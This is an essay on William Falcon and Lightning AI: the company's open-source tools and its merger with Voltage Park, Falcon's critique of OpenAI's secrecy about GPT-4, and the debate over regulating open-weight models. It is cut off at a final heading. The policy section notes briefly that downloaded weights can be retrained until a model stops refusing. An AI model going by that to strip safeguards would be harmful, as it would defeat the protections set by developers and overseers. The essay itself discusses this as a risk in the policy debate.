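# William Falcon and Lightning AI: the case for open-source AI

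## Who is William Falcon, and what does Lightning AI do?

William Falcon is a software developer and the founder and chief executive of Lightning AI, a New York company that sells software and computing power to people who build AI models. Researchers know him best for PyTorch Lightning, a free library that handles much of the routine work of training a model. He developed it as a student and made it public in 2019. In 2023 he criticised OpenAI for withholding the details of its GPT-4 model. He has since argued that AI models should be open and that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself.

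### From a neuroscience lab to Grid.ai

Most of the detail about Falcon's early life comes from Falcon himself, who told the story at length in early 2026 in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *From PhD Side Project to $500M ARR*. The host, Jon Krohn, disclosed on air that he holds a fellowship at Lightning AI. Falcon's family won the US green-card lottery and moved from Caracas to Virginia when he was about 13 and spoke no English. He later joined the Navy and got into SEAL training as an officer, but he never became a SEAL because pneumonia ended his first attempt and illness and injuries ended his second.

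At Columbia University, Falcon worked in a neuroscience laboratory on what people would now call generative AI. Collaborators at Stanford showed photographs to monkey retinas and recorded the activity of the cells, and Falcon's group trained models to reconstruct the photographs from the recordings. One pass through the image collection took 21 days. So he bought GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, built the machines himself and rewrote the code so that four GPUs could train one model together. After that, he recalls, training took "maybe an hour". Using four chips together cannot alone make training 500 times faster, but he thinks the slow runs were on laptops, so most of the gain presumably came from switching to GPUs.

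PyTorch Lightning started in that lab around 2015 as a private tool for trying many ideas without rewriting the surrounding code each time. Falcon called it "research lib". Scott Linderman, a postdoctoral colleague, urged him to tidy it up so that other projects could use it. When PyTorch appeared, Falcon moved the code to it. PyTorch is the open-source library, developed at Facebook, that most AI researchers now use to write their models.

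In between, Falcon co-founded the start-up NextGenVest, which advised students by text message on paying for college, and served as its chief technology officer. Its software suggested which question human advisers should ask a student next. By his count, it helped students obtain about $60 million in aid before the lender CommonBond bought the company. RAISE Summit's *William Falcon*, a conference biography, also lists time at Goldman Sachs.

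In 2018 Falcon began a doctorate at New York University under Kyunghyun Cho, known for his work on machine translation, and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of Facebook AI Research. He credits LeCun with much of Facebook's habit of giving its research software away, and says that people at NYU encouraged him to do the same so that others in the lab could use his code. According to the PyTorch Lightning website, the library was first released in March 2019 and publicly launched in July. Falcon also joined Facebook AI Research as an intern, with a desk near the seven people who then made up the PyTorch team. He says that almost everyone there trained on a single GPU because using several was so awkward, and that the library changed this.

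It also slowed down his own research. Strangers asked for features he didn't need, he spent his nights reviewing their code, and one September he nearly shut the project down. Then investors began writing to him. He flew out to meet some on a Thursday and, he says, had ten offers by Monday. He used the money to found Grid.ai. By August 2022 the company had become Lightning AI, and it announced four new vice-presidents under that name (Lightning AI, 2022).

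### Open source, open-weight and closed

Falcon often says "open source" where a stricter speaker would say "open-weight", and the difference matters for everything he argues later.

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. PyTorch Lightning is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices.

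An AI model is harder to classify because it is more than code. It also includes weights, the numbers the model learns in training, often billions of them, and nobody can run the model without them. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, whether or not the training data and code are public too. For example, anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download Llama 3, run it on their own machines and train it further, but outsiders cannot retrace how Meta made it because Meta has not released the training data. The terms also require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, and that requirement alone keeps Llama 3 from being open source in the strict sense.

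GPT-4 is a closed model. Its weights stay with OpenAI, and everyone else sends it text through OpenAI's service and gets text back.

A few models come close to what "open source" means for software. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the weights, training code and training data of its OLMo models. People still disagree about how much of this a developer must release before calling a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, issued one for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and a detailed description of the data, but not always the data themselves. Some open-source advocates considered this too lenient.

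### How PyTorch Lightning works

PyTorch supplies the mathematics of training and leaves the procedure to the user. A researcher who works in plain PyTorch writes a loop that repeats the same few operations many thousands of times:

1. Take a batch of examples and copy it to the GPU.
2. Run the model on the batch and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers were.
3. Work backwards through the model to find the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change.
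4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then clear the gradient and start again.

The researcher adds more code around this loop to test the model on held-out data, record results, save copies in case the machine crashes and decide when to stop. Little of this code has to do with the research idea, and a mistake such as forgetting to clear the old gradients can spoil a run without producing an error message.

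PyTorch Lightning divides the work between two objects. The researcher writes the scientific part in a `LightningModule`, which contains the model, a `training_step` that takes one batch and returns the loss, and the rule for updating the weights. The library provides the second object, the `Trainer`, which runs the loop, moves the data, triggers the gradient calculation, applies the updates and saves copies of the model. To try a new idea, the researcher changes only the module.

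The division helps most when a researcher moves from one GPU to eight. In plain PyTorch, the researcher must then start eight processes that can connect to one another, wrap the model in a special class, split the data so that no two GPUs get the same examples, and make sure that only one process saves copies of the model. In Lightning, the researcher sets `devices=8` in the `Trainer`, and the code in the module usually stays the same.

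What happens next, in the standard method, is simple arithmetic. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model. Suppose each takes 32 examples per step. The first GPU computes a gradient g₁, the average over its own 32 examples, the second computes g₂ from a different 32, and so on. The GPUs then exchange their results and average them:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

Each of the eight terms is an average over 32 examples, so g is the average over all 8 × 32 = 256 examples. Every GPU applies the same g to its own copy of the model, so the eight copies stay identical. This is the same step a single GPU would have taken with a batch of 256, except for a few components that compute statistics within a batch.

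For a collection of 1.28 million images, one full pass falls from 40,000 steps to 5,000. The speedup is less than eightfold because the GPUs spend part of each step exchanging gradients. The model also gets an eighth as many updates per pass, each from a less noisy gradient. Researchers commonly increase the step size to compensate, which the `Trainer` does not do automatically.

This method also requires the whole model to fit on each GPU, and the largest language models are too big for that. Engineers instead split the weights of these models across GPUs. Lightning supports this too, but Falcon concedes in the SuperDataScience interview that the library "can get frustrating" for people who want to design their own way of splitting. He wrote it when researchers mostly changed the mathematics and left the distribution of work alone. For people who want more control, the company offers Fabric,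 a thinner layer that lets researchers write their own training loop. They can also use plain PyTorch.

Falcon says that the "vast majority" of enterprises and start-ups use PyTorch Lightning and that only a few frontier laboratories work in PyTorch directly. He gave no figures for this, and rival tools, such as those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, do a similar job. The evidence is stronger for named users such as Nvidia, which built its NeMo toolkit for language models on the library. Falcon puts total downloads at close to 400 million. That shows heavy use but is a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

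### What the company gives away and what it sells

Lightning AI has released several other tools under the same Apache 2.0 licence. One of them, LitServe, is the counterpart of PyTorch Lightning for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). It turns a model into a service that can take requests from many users. It groups requests so that the GPU handles several at once, and sends answers back piece by piece as the model produces them. Falcon says the company built LitServe because developers were using general web frameworks and writing those functions themselves each time. He also says all of the company's own inference runs on it.

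Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, with code under the GPL. This licence requires anyone who distributes software built on the code to release that software under the GPL too, which is why many companies avoid such code. Within weeks, Lightning AI wrote its own version, Lit-LLaMA, and released it under Apache 2.0. In the project's documentation, the company argued that AI should be fully open source and part of collective knowledge, and that the GPL kept Meta's code from being combined with the rest of the field's software.

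The Apache licence covered only the rewritten code. Meta still controlled the weights, which it offered to approved researchers for non-commercial use, so a business could build freely on Lit-LLaMA but had no right to run Meta's model with it. LitGPT, the successor, supports many families of open-weight models and includes ready-made recipes for training them from scratch or adapting them to a particular task. It also carries the Apache licence, but each model remains under its developer's terms.

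Lightning AI's main commercial product is Studios, a workspace on a remote machine that customers open in a browser or connect to from a laptop. The workspace keeps its files and settings between sessions, and several people can work in it together. Users can start on an ordinary processor and switch to GPUs when they need them. The company also sells GPU time and hosted inference, which means it runs a customer's model and keeps it available. There is a free tier with a monthly allowance. Falcon admits that ending it would probably be more profitable, but says he keeps it because he could not have done his own work as a student without access to such machines.

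None of the free tools requires buying the paid ones. A doctoral student can run PyTorch Lightning on a university's computers for years without paying the company. But if that student later works somewhere that has a budget and doesn't want to manage machines, they are an obvious customer for Studios.

### The merger with Voltage Park

Until recently, Lightning AI owned almost none of the hardware its customers used. They rented GPUs from Amazon or another provider and connected the company's software to them. Falcon says this held back growth because Amazon's prices put customers off and the company lost deals worth millions when it could not find enough GPUs. The company had raised $50 million in November 2024, according to *Lightning AI and Voltage Park Complete Merger* (2026) by its law firm, Cooley, but a large fleet of chips costs many times that.

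Voltage Park, which merged with Lightning AI, was a "neocloud", one of the newer companies that rent out data centres full of GPUs. W.Media's *Nonprofit purchases $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023) described it as a wholly owned subsidiary of the Navigation Fund, a non-profit, with 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency as a co-founder of Ripple, set up the fund. Lightning AI was a customer of Voltage Park before the merger, which Falcon compares to putting the Mac and its operating system together.

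The two companies announced the completed merger on 21 January 2026 and kept the Lightning AI name. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that acted for Voltage Park, gave the combined value as more than $2.5 billion. In its announcement, Lightning AI reported more than 400,000 users, over 35,000 GPUs and annual recurring revenue above $500 million, up from $18 million in 2024. (Voltage Park published the same text with 36,000 GPUs.) Annual recurring revenue is a projection of what customers are paying now over a full year. The figure covers both businesses, and Lightning AI did not divide it between software and rented chips in the announcement, so it does not show how much Falcon's original company was earning.

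McCaleb's Navigation Fund appears to remain a major owner. According to ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park* (2026), which summarises a Forbes report, the fund started Voltage Park with a $900 million grant and will hold "a significant stake" in the merged company. That would be natural if the fund still owned all of Voltage Park when the deal closed. ChainCatcher's summary does not give the size of the stake, and the companies' own announcement does not mention the fund.

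### The other executives

Two of the most senior people under Falcon came from Voltage Park. Ozan Kaya, its former chief executive, is now president of Lightning AI, and Saurabh Giri kept his post as chief product and technology officer. In the merger announcement, both talked about the product, and neither mentioned open models or regulation. Kaya predicted that the next cloud platforms would be "AI-native from day one", and Giri said customers would get inference software free with their GPUs instead of paying other firms for it, as they do now.

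Luca Antiga, Lightning AI's chief technology officer from 2022 and the executive with the longest record in open-source AI, has left the company. An Italian bioengineer, he contributed to PyTorch in its early days and co-wrote a textbook on it. When Lightning AI joined the PyTorch Foundation, the neutral body that looks after PyTorch, in October 2023, the foundation announced that he was taking the company's seat on its governing board. A year later the foundation's Technical Advisory Council made him its first chair (PyTorch Foundation, 2024). In April 2026 Domyn (2026), a company in Milan and New York that builds AI for banks, governments and heavy industry, named him chief technology officer and said he would give up the council chair.

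Antiga spoke publicly about openness while he was at Lightning AI, mostly about tools. In a company post on joint work with Meta, he praised PyTorch's creators for their "strong community ethos" and said that Lightning had grown from similar ideas. This is an argument for sharing the software people use to build models, whereas Falcon also argues for sharing the models themselves.

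## What did Falcon object to in OpenAI's GPT-4 report?

Falcon's best-known statement on openness is a complaint about the 98-page report that OpenAI published when it announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. After he posted a meme about the report, a VentureBeat journalist asked him what the biggest issues were. He answered that a company has every right to keep its methods secret, but it shouldn't then present its results as research. He also thought that OpenAI was setting a bad precedent for start-ups, that outsiders would have no way to fix the model when it went wrong, and that nobody could properly audit it.

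### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains only a few lines on how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, using public data such as web pages and data it had licensed. It then refined the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI withheld the details of the architecture, the number of weights, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the data and the training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

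The report disclosed much more about results. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. OpenAI also published poor results, such as a programming-contest rating below the 5th percentile. For each exam, the company looked for questions that had appeared in the training data, scored the exam with and without them, and reported the lower figure. A long annex, the "system card", describes risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks and the steps OpenAI took against them.

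The report also has a scientific result that has little to do with exams. A developer can't afford to train a model of this size several times to see what works, so it helps to know in advance how good the model will be. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computation used for training and L is the model's final loss. The constants a, b and c come from the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, while c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the team used the curve to accurately predict its final loss. They used a similar method to predict GPT-4's success rate on most groups of problems in a programming test, though the model did worse than expected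 on the easiest group.

### Could anyone check the results?

Falcon told VentureBeat that OpenAI's document looked like a paper but gave readers no way to validate what was in it. If a company says its product is ten times faster, he said, people take that with a grain of salt. Readers expect a paper to compare its model with something public, name the data and usually provide code that others can run. Ben Schmidt of the mapping company Nomic AI also commented on the document's appearance in Schmidt (2023), *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, a thread that went viral on the day of the release. He passed on a colleague's observation that OpenAI had used the page template of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. But the document's author was OpenAI itself, which published it on its own website.

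Falcon's phrase "no way to validate" was too strong because he conflated reproducing GPT-4 with checking its scores. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the model from the report's description, but they could check its scores on public tests by giving it the same questions. MMLU and many of the other tests were public, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 (with a waiting list at first), and it released Evals, its software for running such tests, as open source.

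But re-running a test only partly checks OpenAI's results. OpenAI measured many of the benchmark scores on the base model, before the human-feedback stage, while customers got the refined version. It could also change the model behind the service at any time. The bigger problem is that a model may do well on a test because it saw the questions in training. OpenAI checked for this and found parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, in GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of the results. Only someone with the training data can run such a check. Falcon's complaint is strongest against the scaling prediction, the part of the report that most resembles science. That prediction is even harder to verify, because OpenAI plotted computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, without giving the actual amount, and measured the loss on its private code.

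Falcon's word "masquerading" is harsher than the facts support, since OpenAI listed its omissions near the start of the document. He also dated the change too exactly when he said that OpenAI had become really closed that day. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 model, though it published the model's size and the mix of its training data. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post and no paper.

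Falcon was one of many critics, and he remarked that a lot of the others were OpenAI's competitors. One competitor was Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-model company Stability AI. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI instead. But Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quoted similar complaints from university researchers who had no competing product. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thought it misleading to call the document a technical report when it had no technical details.

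### What does an auditor need?

Falcon expected GPT-4 to go wrong, and pointed out that such models already gave people false information. He asked how ethical researchers could then suggest solutions. They can do some of this work without seeing inside the model. Before GPT-4 came out, as Vice mentioned, researchers had found that strange words from a Reddit forum about counting made ChatGPT malfunction. But this example supports Falcon's point, because Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the words while examining GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose weights are public and which shared most of their vocabulary with OpenAI's closed models. They could see the malfunctions in ChatGPT, but had needed the open models to know which words to test.

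Different jobs call for different access:

| What an outsider wants to do | What they need |
|---|---|
| Find false or harmful answers | Access through the developer's service |
| Repeat a published test | The same version of the model and the exact prompts |
| Rule out that the model saw the test questions in training | The training data, or a trusted person who can search it |
| Look for the cause of a fault inside the model | The weights |
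| Build the model again | Data, code, method and a great deal of computing power |

An auditor mostly tests the model and inspects records that the public can't see, and rarely needs to rebuild it.

Falcon compared an undisclosed model to a bank that doesn't belong to FINRA, the self-regulator of the US brokerage industry, and asked how anyone was supposed to regulate it. His general point is clear, though FINRA oversees brokers and other bodies oversee banks. But FINRA's examiners inspect a firm's records in private, and brokers don't have to publish their clients' accounts or give their trading software to competitors. So his comparison is also a good argument for having an inspector with the power to demand documents, but it doesn't do much to justify publishing a model's weights or training recipe.

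OpenAI had offered something that sounds similar. In the report, it said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share further technical details with additional outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value. But OpenAI would choose those parties and decide what to show them, and no bank examiner would accept those terms. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Her position addresses Falcon's worry about audits without requiring open models. It doesn't address his worry about the wider research community, because a handful of appointed inspectors can't replace thousands of people trying out fixes.

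### OpenAI's defence

Vincent's article for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, includes Whittlestone's comments and the fullest reply from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make and that many others wanted to make the same thing. He admitted that safety was not yet as important a reason for withholding details as competition.

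Falcon told VentureBeat that OpenAI definitely cared about ethics and had been thoughtful about preventing harm, but that in this case it simply wanted to stop people copying the model. He said imitations were arriving faster with every launch. As an example, he said that OpenAI had created Stable Diffusion and that Stability AI had replicated it a "few years" later. Stable Diffusion is Stability AI's own model, and Falcon presumably meant DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021, and Stable Diffusion came out 19 months later, in August 2022. These mistakes don't affect his explanation of the secrecy. He thought companies should guard their data instead and worry less about keeping models closed.

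Sutskever's safety argument was that models were getting more powerful, and at some point anyone who wanted to could quite easily use them to do great harm, so it would make no sense to give them away. He said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to plan on openness, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) summarises a talk he gave at Stanford the next month. In it he granted that open models keep power from concentrating in the hands of those who build them, but he still thought it would be irresponsible to open the powerful models of the future.

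This is a serious argument against releasing weights, and perhaps against publishing methods, but it doesn't explain everything OpenAI withheld. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, complained to Vice that the company hadn't disclosed the hours its human evaluators worked or the emissions from training. It is hard to see how a criminal would use either figure, but a competitor might estimate the amount of computation from the emissions, so competition has to be the reason for withholding details like these.

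Schmidt suspected that OpenAI also hid its training data to make itself harder to sue. Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on a public dataset, so artists could look up whether their pictures were in it, and some of them sued. Sutskever told Vincent that training data is technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for the same reason it withheld the number of weights. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material, Sutskever did not reply. He did agree that outside study of models would be good, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access for that purpose.

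Sutskever was wrong about how opinion would change, even inside OpenAI. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August OpenAI released the gpt-oss family of open-weight models, which Hugging Face introduced to developers in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). OpenAI did not publish the models' training data, and it kept its flagship models closed.

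The case that he was right about the danger is stronger. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its new model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

### Did other developers follow OpenAI?

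Falcon feared that start-ups whose founders hadn't come out of academia and didn't share its values would follow OpenAI's example. He considered Meta the most open of the big companies and said Google always published papers that others could replicate, even if only four people in the world had the skill. He was too generous to Google. Its 2022 paper on the PaLM language model gave the model's size, architecture and mix of training text, but Google never released the text itself, half of which was social-media conversation. Two months after the interview, Google published a report on PaLM 2 that withheld the model's size and architectural details.

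The best evidence across companies comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics, mostly from Stanford, have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (data, labour, computation), 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern its use after release. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the team gathered the information on the other six.

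Falcon was right about Meta in 2023, when it ranked first among the six companies that appear in all three editions. But OpenAI ranked second, ahead of Google, only seven months after the GPT-4 report. A company can earn many of the points for things like clear usage policies, so it could score well while keeping how it built its models secret. By 2025, Meta ranked last of the six and OpenAI second to last.

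The average score across all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped reporting how much computation and energy its training used.

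This fits Falcon's prediction better than it fits his explanation. Mistral lost 37 points in a year, more than any other company, and its founders were researchers from Google DeepMind and the Meta laboratory Falcon had praised. Midjourney, which scored 14, was already secretive before GPT-4. AI21 Labs and Writer, both start-ups, finished in the top group with IBM, which scored 95. The most transparent companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation. None of this shows that OpenAI's example was the cause, since all of these companies faced the same commercial pressure.

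Falcon's complaint about unverifiable benchmarks still applies. Wan and colleagues found that developers test their main models extensively but often publish too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions.

Developers now write at length about risk. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that indexes model cards, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. OpenAI's post on Astra covers the model's hacking ability, safeguards against abuse, alignment, and monitoring, but has no section on how the company built it. Outsiders can learn far more about what OpenAI fears its model might do than they could in 2023, but the index found that companies were most opaque about training data and computation.

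Meta has moved away from openness and partly back. In April 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, its first since completely overhauling its AI work, and Mark Zuckerberg promised open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a PC with one graphics card. In October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a far larger model with 816 billion of them. Muse Spark Open is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and Meta had already released version 1.3 in September.

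Open weights let outsiders examine how a model works. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, for example, Raschka compared the memory that Glimmer needs for each piece of text it reads (52 kibibytes) with that of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 (840). But the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. According to Meta's description of Glimmer's training, which IT-Online reprinted, the small model learns to imitate the outputs of Muse Spark on a "similar data mix" to the one Meta used for Muse Spark. Meta doesn't specify that mix in the passage. Developers of open-weight models normally leave out such details. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable releases and found none with the description of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

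## What does Falcon think governments should regulate?

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those capable enough to pose significant risks (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*). Under model licensing, developers need government permission to build or release certain models.

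Altman wanted the rules to start above some threshold of capability. According to *The AI Challenge*, a guest essay by Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, Altman's testimony also suggested forbidding open-source releases above the threshold (Schneider, 2023). Altman later tweeted that "we shouldn't mess with" models below it. Chavez expected the threshold to be hard to set. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published principles that set no threshold and would require anyone working on generative AI models to have a licence, apparently whatever the model's size.

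On 6 June, Hawley and the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA. Meta had offered the model's weights only to approved researchers, but within days they were on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Senator Josh Hawley's office published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and when it thought a model should not be public at all. One example that worried them was that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT refused.

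The senators did not propose a ban or a licence in the letter. They accepted that outsiders can study and repair an open model in ways that GPT-4 doesn't readily allow, and that open models could help keep a few corporations from dominating AI. But they objected that an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors", whereas a company can update a closed model when people abuse it.

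### Falcon's suspicion

Falcon told VentureBeat that the letter was "super surprising". He said he didn't want to feed conspiracy theories, but it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". He gave no evidence for this. Altman had testified before the same subcommittee three weeks earlier, and the senators did compare Meta's thin documentation unfavourably with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4, the model whose secrecy had annoyed Falcon in March. But they also warned that centralising AI could entrench the incumbents, and OpenAI is unlikely to have asked for that warning.

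A more careful version of the suspicion is that companies can shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage through open testimony, without cooperating secretly. This is known as regulatory capture. Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley, told VentureBeat that Microsoft, acting through OpenAI, was "running scared" of open models as it had once been of Linux. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted an open-source developer's warning that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" couldn't comply with a licensing regime. A company that spends $100 million on training a model could bear a compliance bill of, say, $1 million, but the same bill would end most university projects.

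This argument is stronger against Hawley's principles than against Altman's proposal. If regulators set the threshold high enough, the developer at the dining table would never need a licence. The requirement would instead affect companies, such as Meta, that want to give away models as powerful as OpenAI's best.

Altman later moved away from the idea of licences. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow America down in its race with China. Goldman noted that the senators barely challenged him on the change. OpenAI dropped the plan just as open competitors were getting stronger, which would be odd timing if it had wanted licences mainly as a barrier against them. But it may have decided that the rules would burden it more than anyone else, so the reversal doesn't settle what Altman's motives were in 2023.

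Falcon's other remark to VentureBeat was about jurisdiction. Warner (2023) reported in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* that the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by Abu Dhabi's government, had released a model with 40 billion weights on 25 May 2023. The model shares his name by coincidence. Falcon asked what Congress was going to do: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?"

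Congress could not, but it did have some power over what goes into such a model, because the institute had trained its model on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The United States can restrict who gets its chips even where it can't restrict who publishes weights. Restricting chips works only before training, so it does nothing about a model that is already on the internet.

Neither remark is directly about licensing, and Falcon appears never to have said publicly whether governments should license models. The claim that he opposes licensing is an inference from what he said in 2023 and a principle he stated two years later.

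### "Regulate applications, not technology"

In an interview published on 19 May 2025 by DataCamp, an online school for data skills, Falcon said governments should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. They could outlaw deepfakes, for instance, without restricting the models people use to make them.

President Trump signed a law of roughly this kind on the same day. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act imposes no duties on developers for building or releasing an image model. In August 2026, it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only some AI legislation.

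Others had already argued for this principle. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) that he and Yann LeCun, Falcon's doctoral supervisor, had distinguished technology from applications. Ng gave the example of a foundation model, a general model that others adapt to many purposes. The model is technology, while a chat website or medical device that uses it is an application. Ng wanted good rules for applications, and he accused some companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI because they would rather not compete with open source. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, had told VentureBeat in June 2023 that it was often better to regulate uses than availability.

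The European Union's AI Act regulates applications, as Falcon recommends, but it also regulates the technology itself, which he opposes. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the teaching group fast.ai, cited the Act's rules for "high-risk applications" as rules governments could adopt without concentrating power in a few companies. Ng also liked those parts, such as the rules for software that sorts job applications, but objected to the reporting duties for developers of foundation models. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 includes both rules for applications and duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties are lighter for open-source models unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

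Falcon's analogies to cars and weapons don't help him much, because governments regulate both the products and their use. Drivers must obey speed limits, but manufacturers must also build cars to federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall when a part turns out to be dangerous. Commercial gun makers in the United States need a federal licence, and since 1986 the law has barred civilians from owning newly made machine guns. The car is the better comparison for someone who dislikes licensing, because American car makers certify their own vehicles and don't wait for approval, though this is still regulation of the technology.

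### A model with too many uses

Regulating how AI is used works well when an identifiable organisation uses a model for a known purpose. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, an inspector can check the hospital, demand test results and order it to stop. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises governments on AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this approach can't cover everything (openparliament.ca). He compared regulating uses one at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole, because nobody can list all the uses of ChatGPT. People will use it in health care one day and in space exploration the next.

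Falcon could answer that laws against fraud or murder don't list every possible method either. That is a good answer for most crimes, but it is much weaker when the harm would be so large that punishing someone afterwards does little to make up for it. Making a biological weapon is already illegal, and a second law against using AI for it won't deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. Harris said the model itself is the source of the most extreme risks, so the law has to cover the model. He also wanted rules for applications, and thought the two kinds of rules complemented each other.

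Open weights make this harder because, as the senators wrote, nobody can take them back. The developer of a closed model can see suspicious requests, refuse them, close the account and quickly change the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model without the developer seeing and train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working, and criminals, unlike car owners in a recall, would prefer to keep the fault.

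Defenders of open models reply that what matters is the risk a release adds:

added risk = risk with the model released − risk from what people can already get

Manning used this reasoning to defend LLaMA. Its largest version had about 60 billion weights, he said, compared with 20 billion for a model that volunteers had already published and 175 billion or more for the biggest closed models. The UAE's model was better, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. But the number of weights is a rough measure of ability. Meta had reported that a version of LLaMA with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests.

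For some harms, the added risk was small. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, had earlier worked on anti-spam software. He told VentureBeat that spammers wouldn't bother with language models because they had much cheaper methods.

But small additions can accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely than it was before that release. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though the ten releases together make the attack 63% more likely (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The argument also fails for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because nothing comparable is available yet. Manning was defending a particular model in 2023, and he explicitly based his judgement on its limited abilities.

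Another reply is that more people can look for faults in an open model. Researchers studying open models had found the strange words that broke ChatGPT, and the fast.ai essay cited cybersecurity as a field where broad participation had made everyone safer. In ordinary software, though, maintainers fix the bugs people find and users install the fixes. With open weights, the people who most need to install a fix may refuse to. Public scrutiny therefore helps most with faults that honest users want to avoid, such as false answers and bias.

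Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is plausible in cybersecurity, since a company can use a model to find and fix holes in its own systems before attackers exploit them. A developer could give trusted defenders access without publishing the weights, but someone would have to decide who counts as trusted, and a small hospital's IT department might be excluded.

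### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

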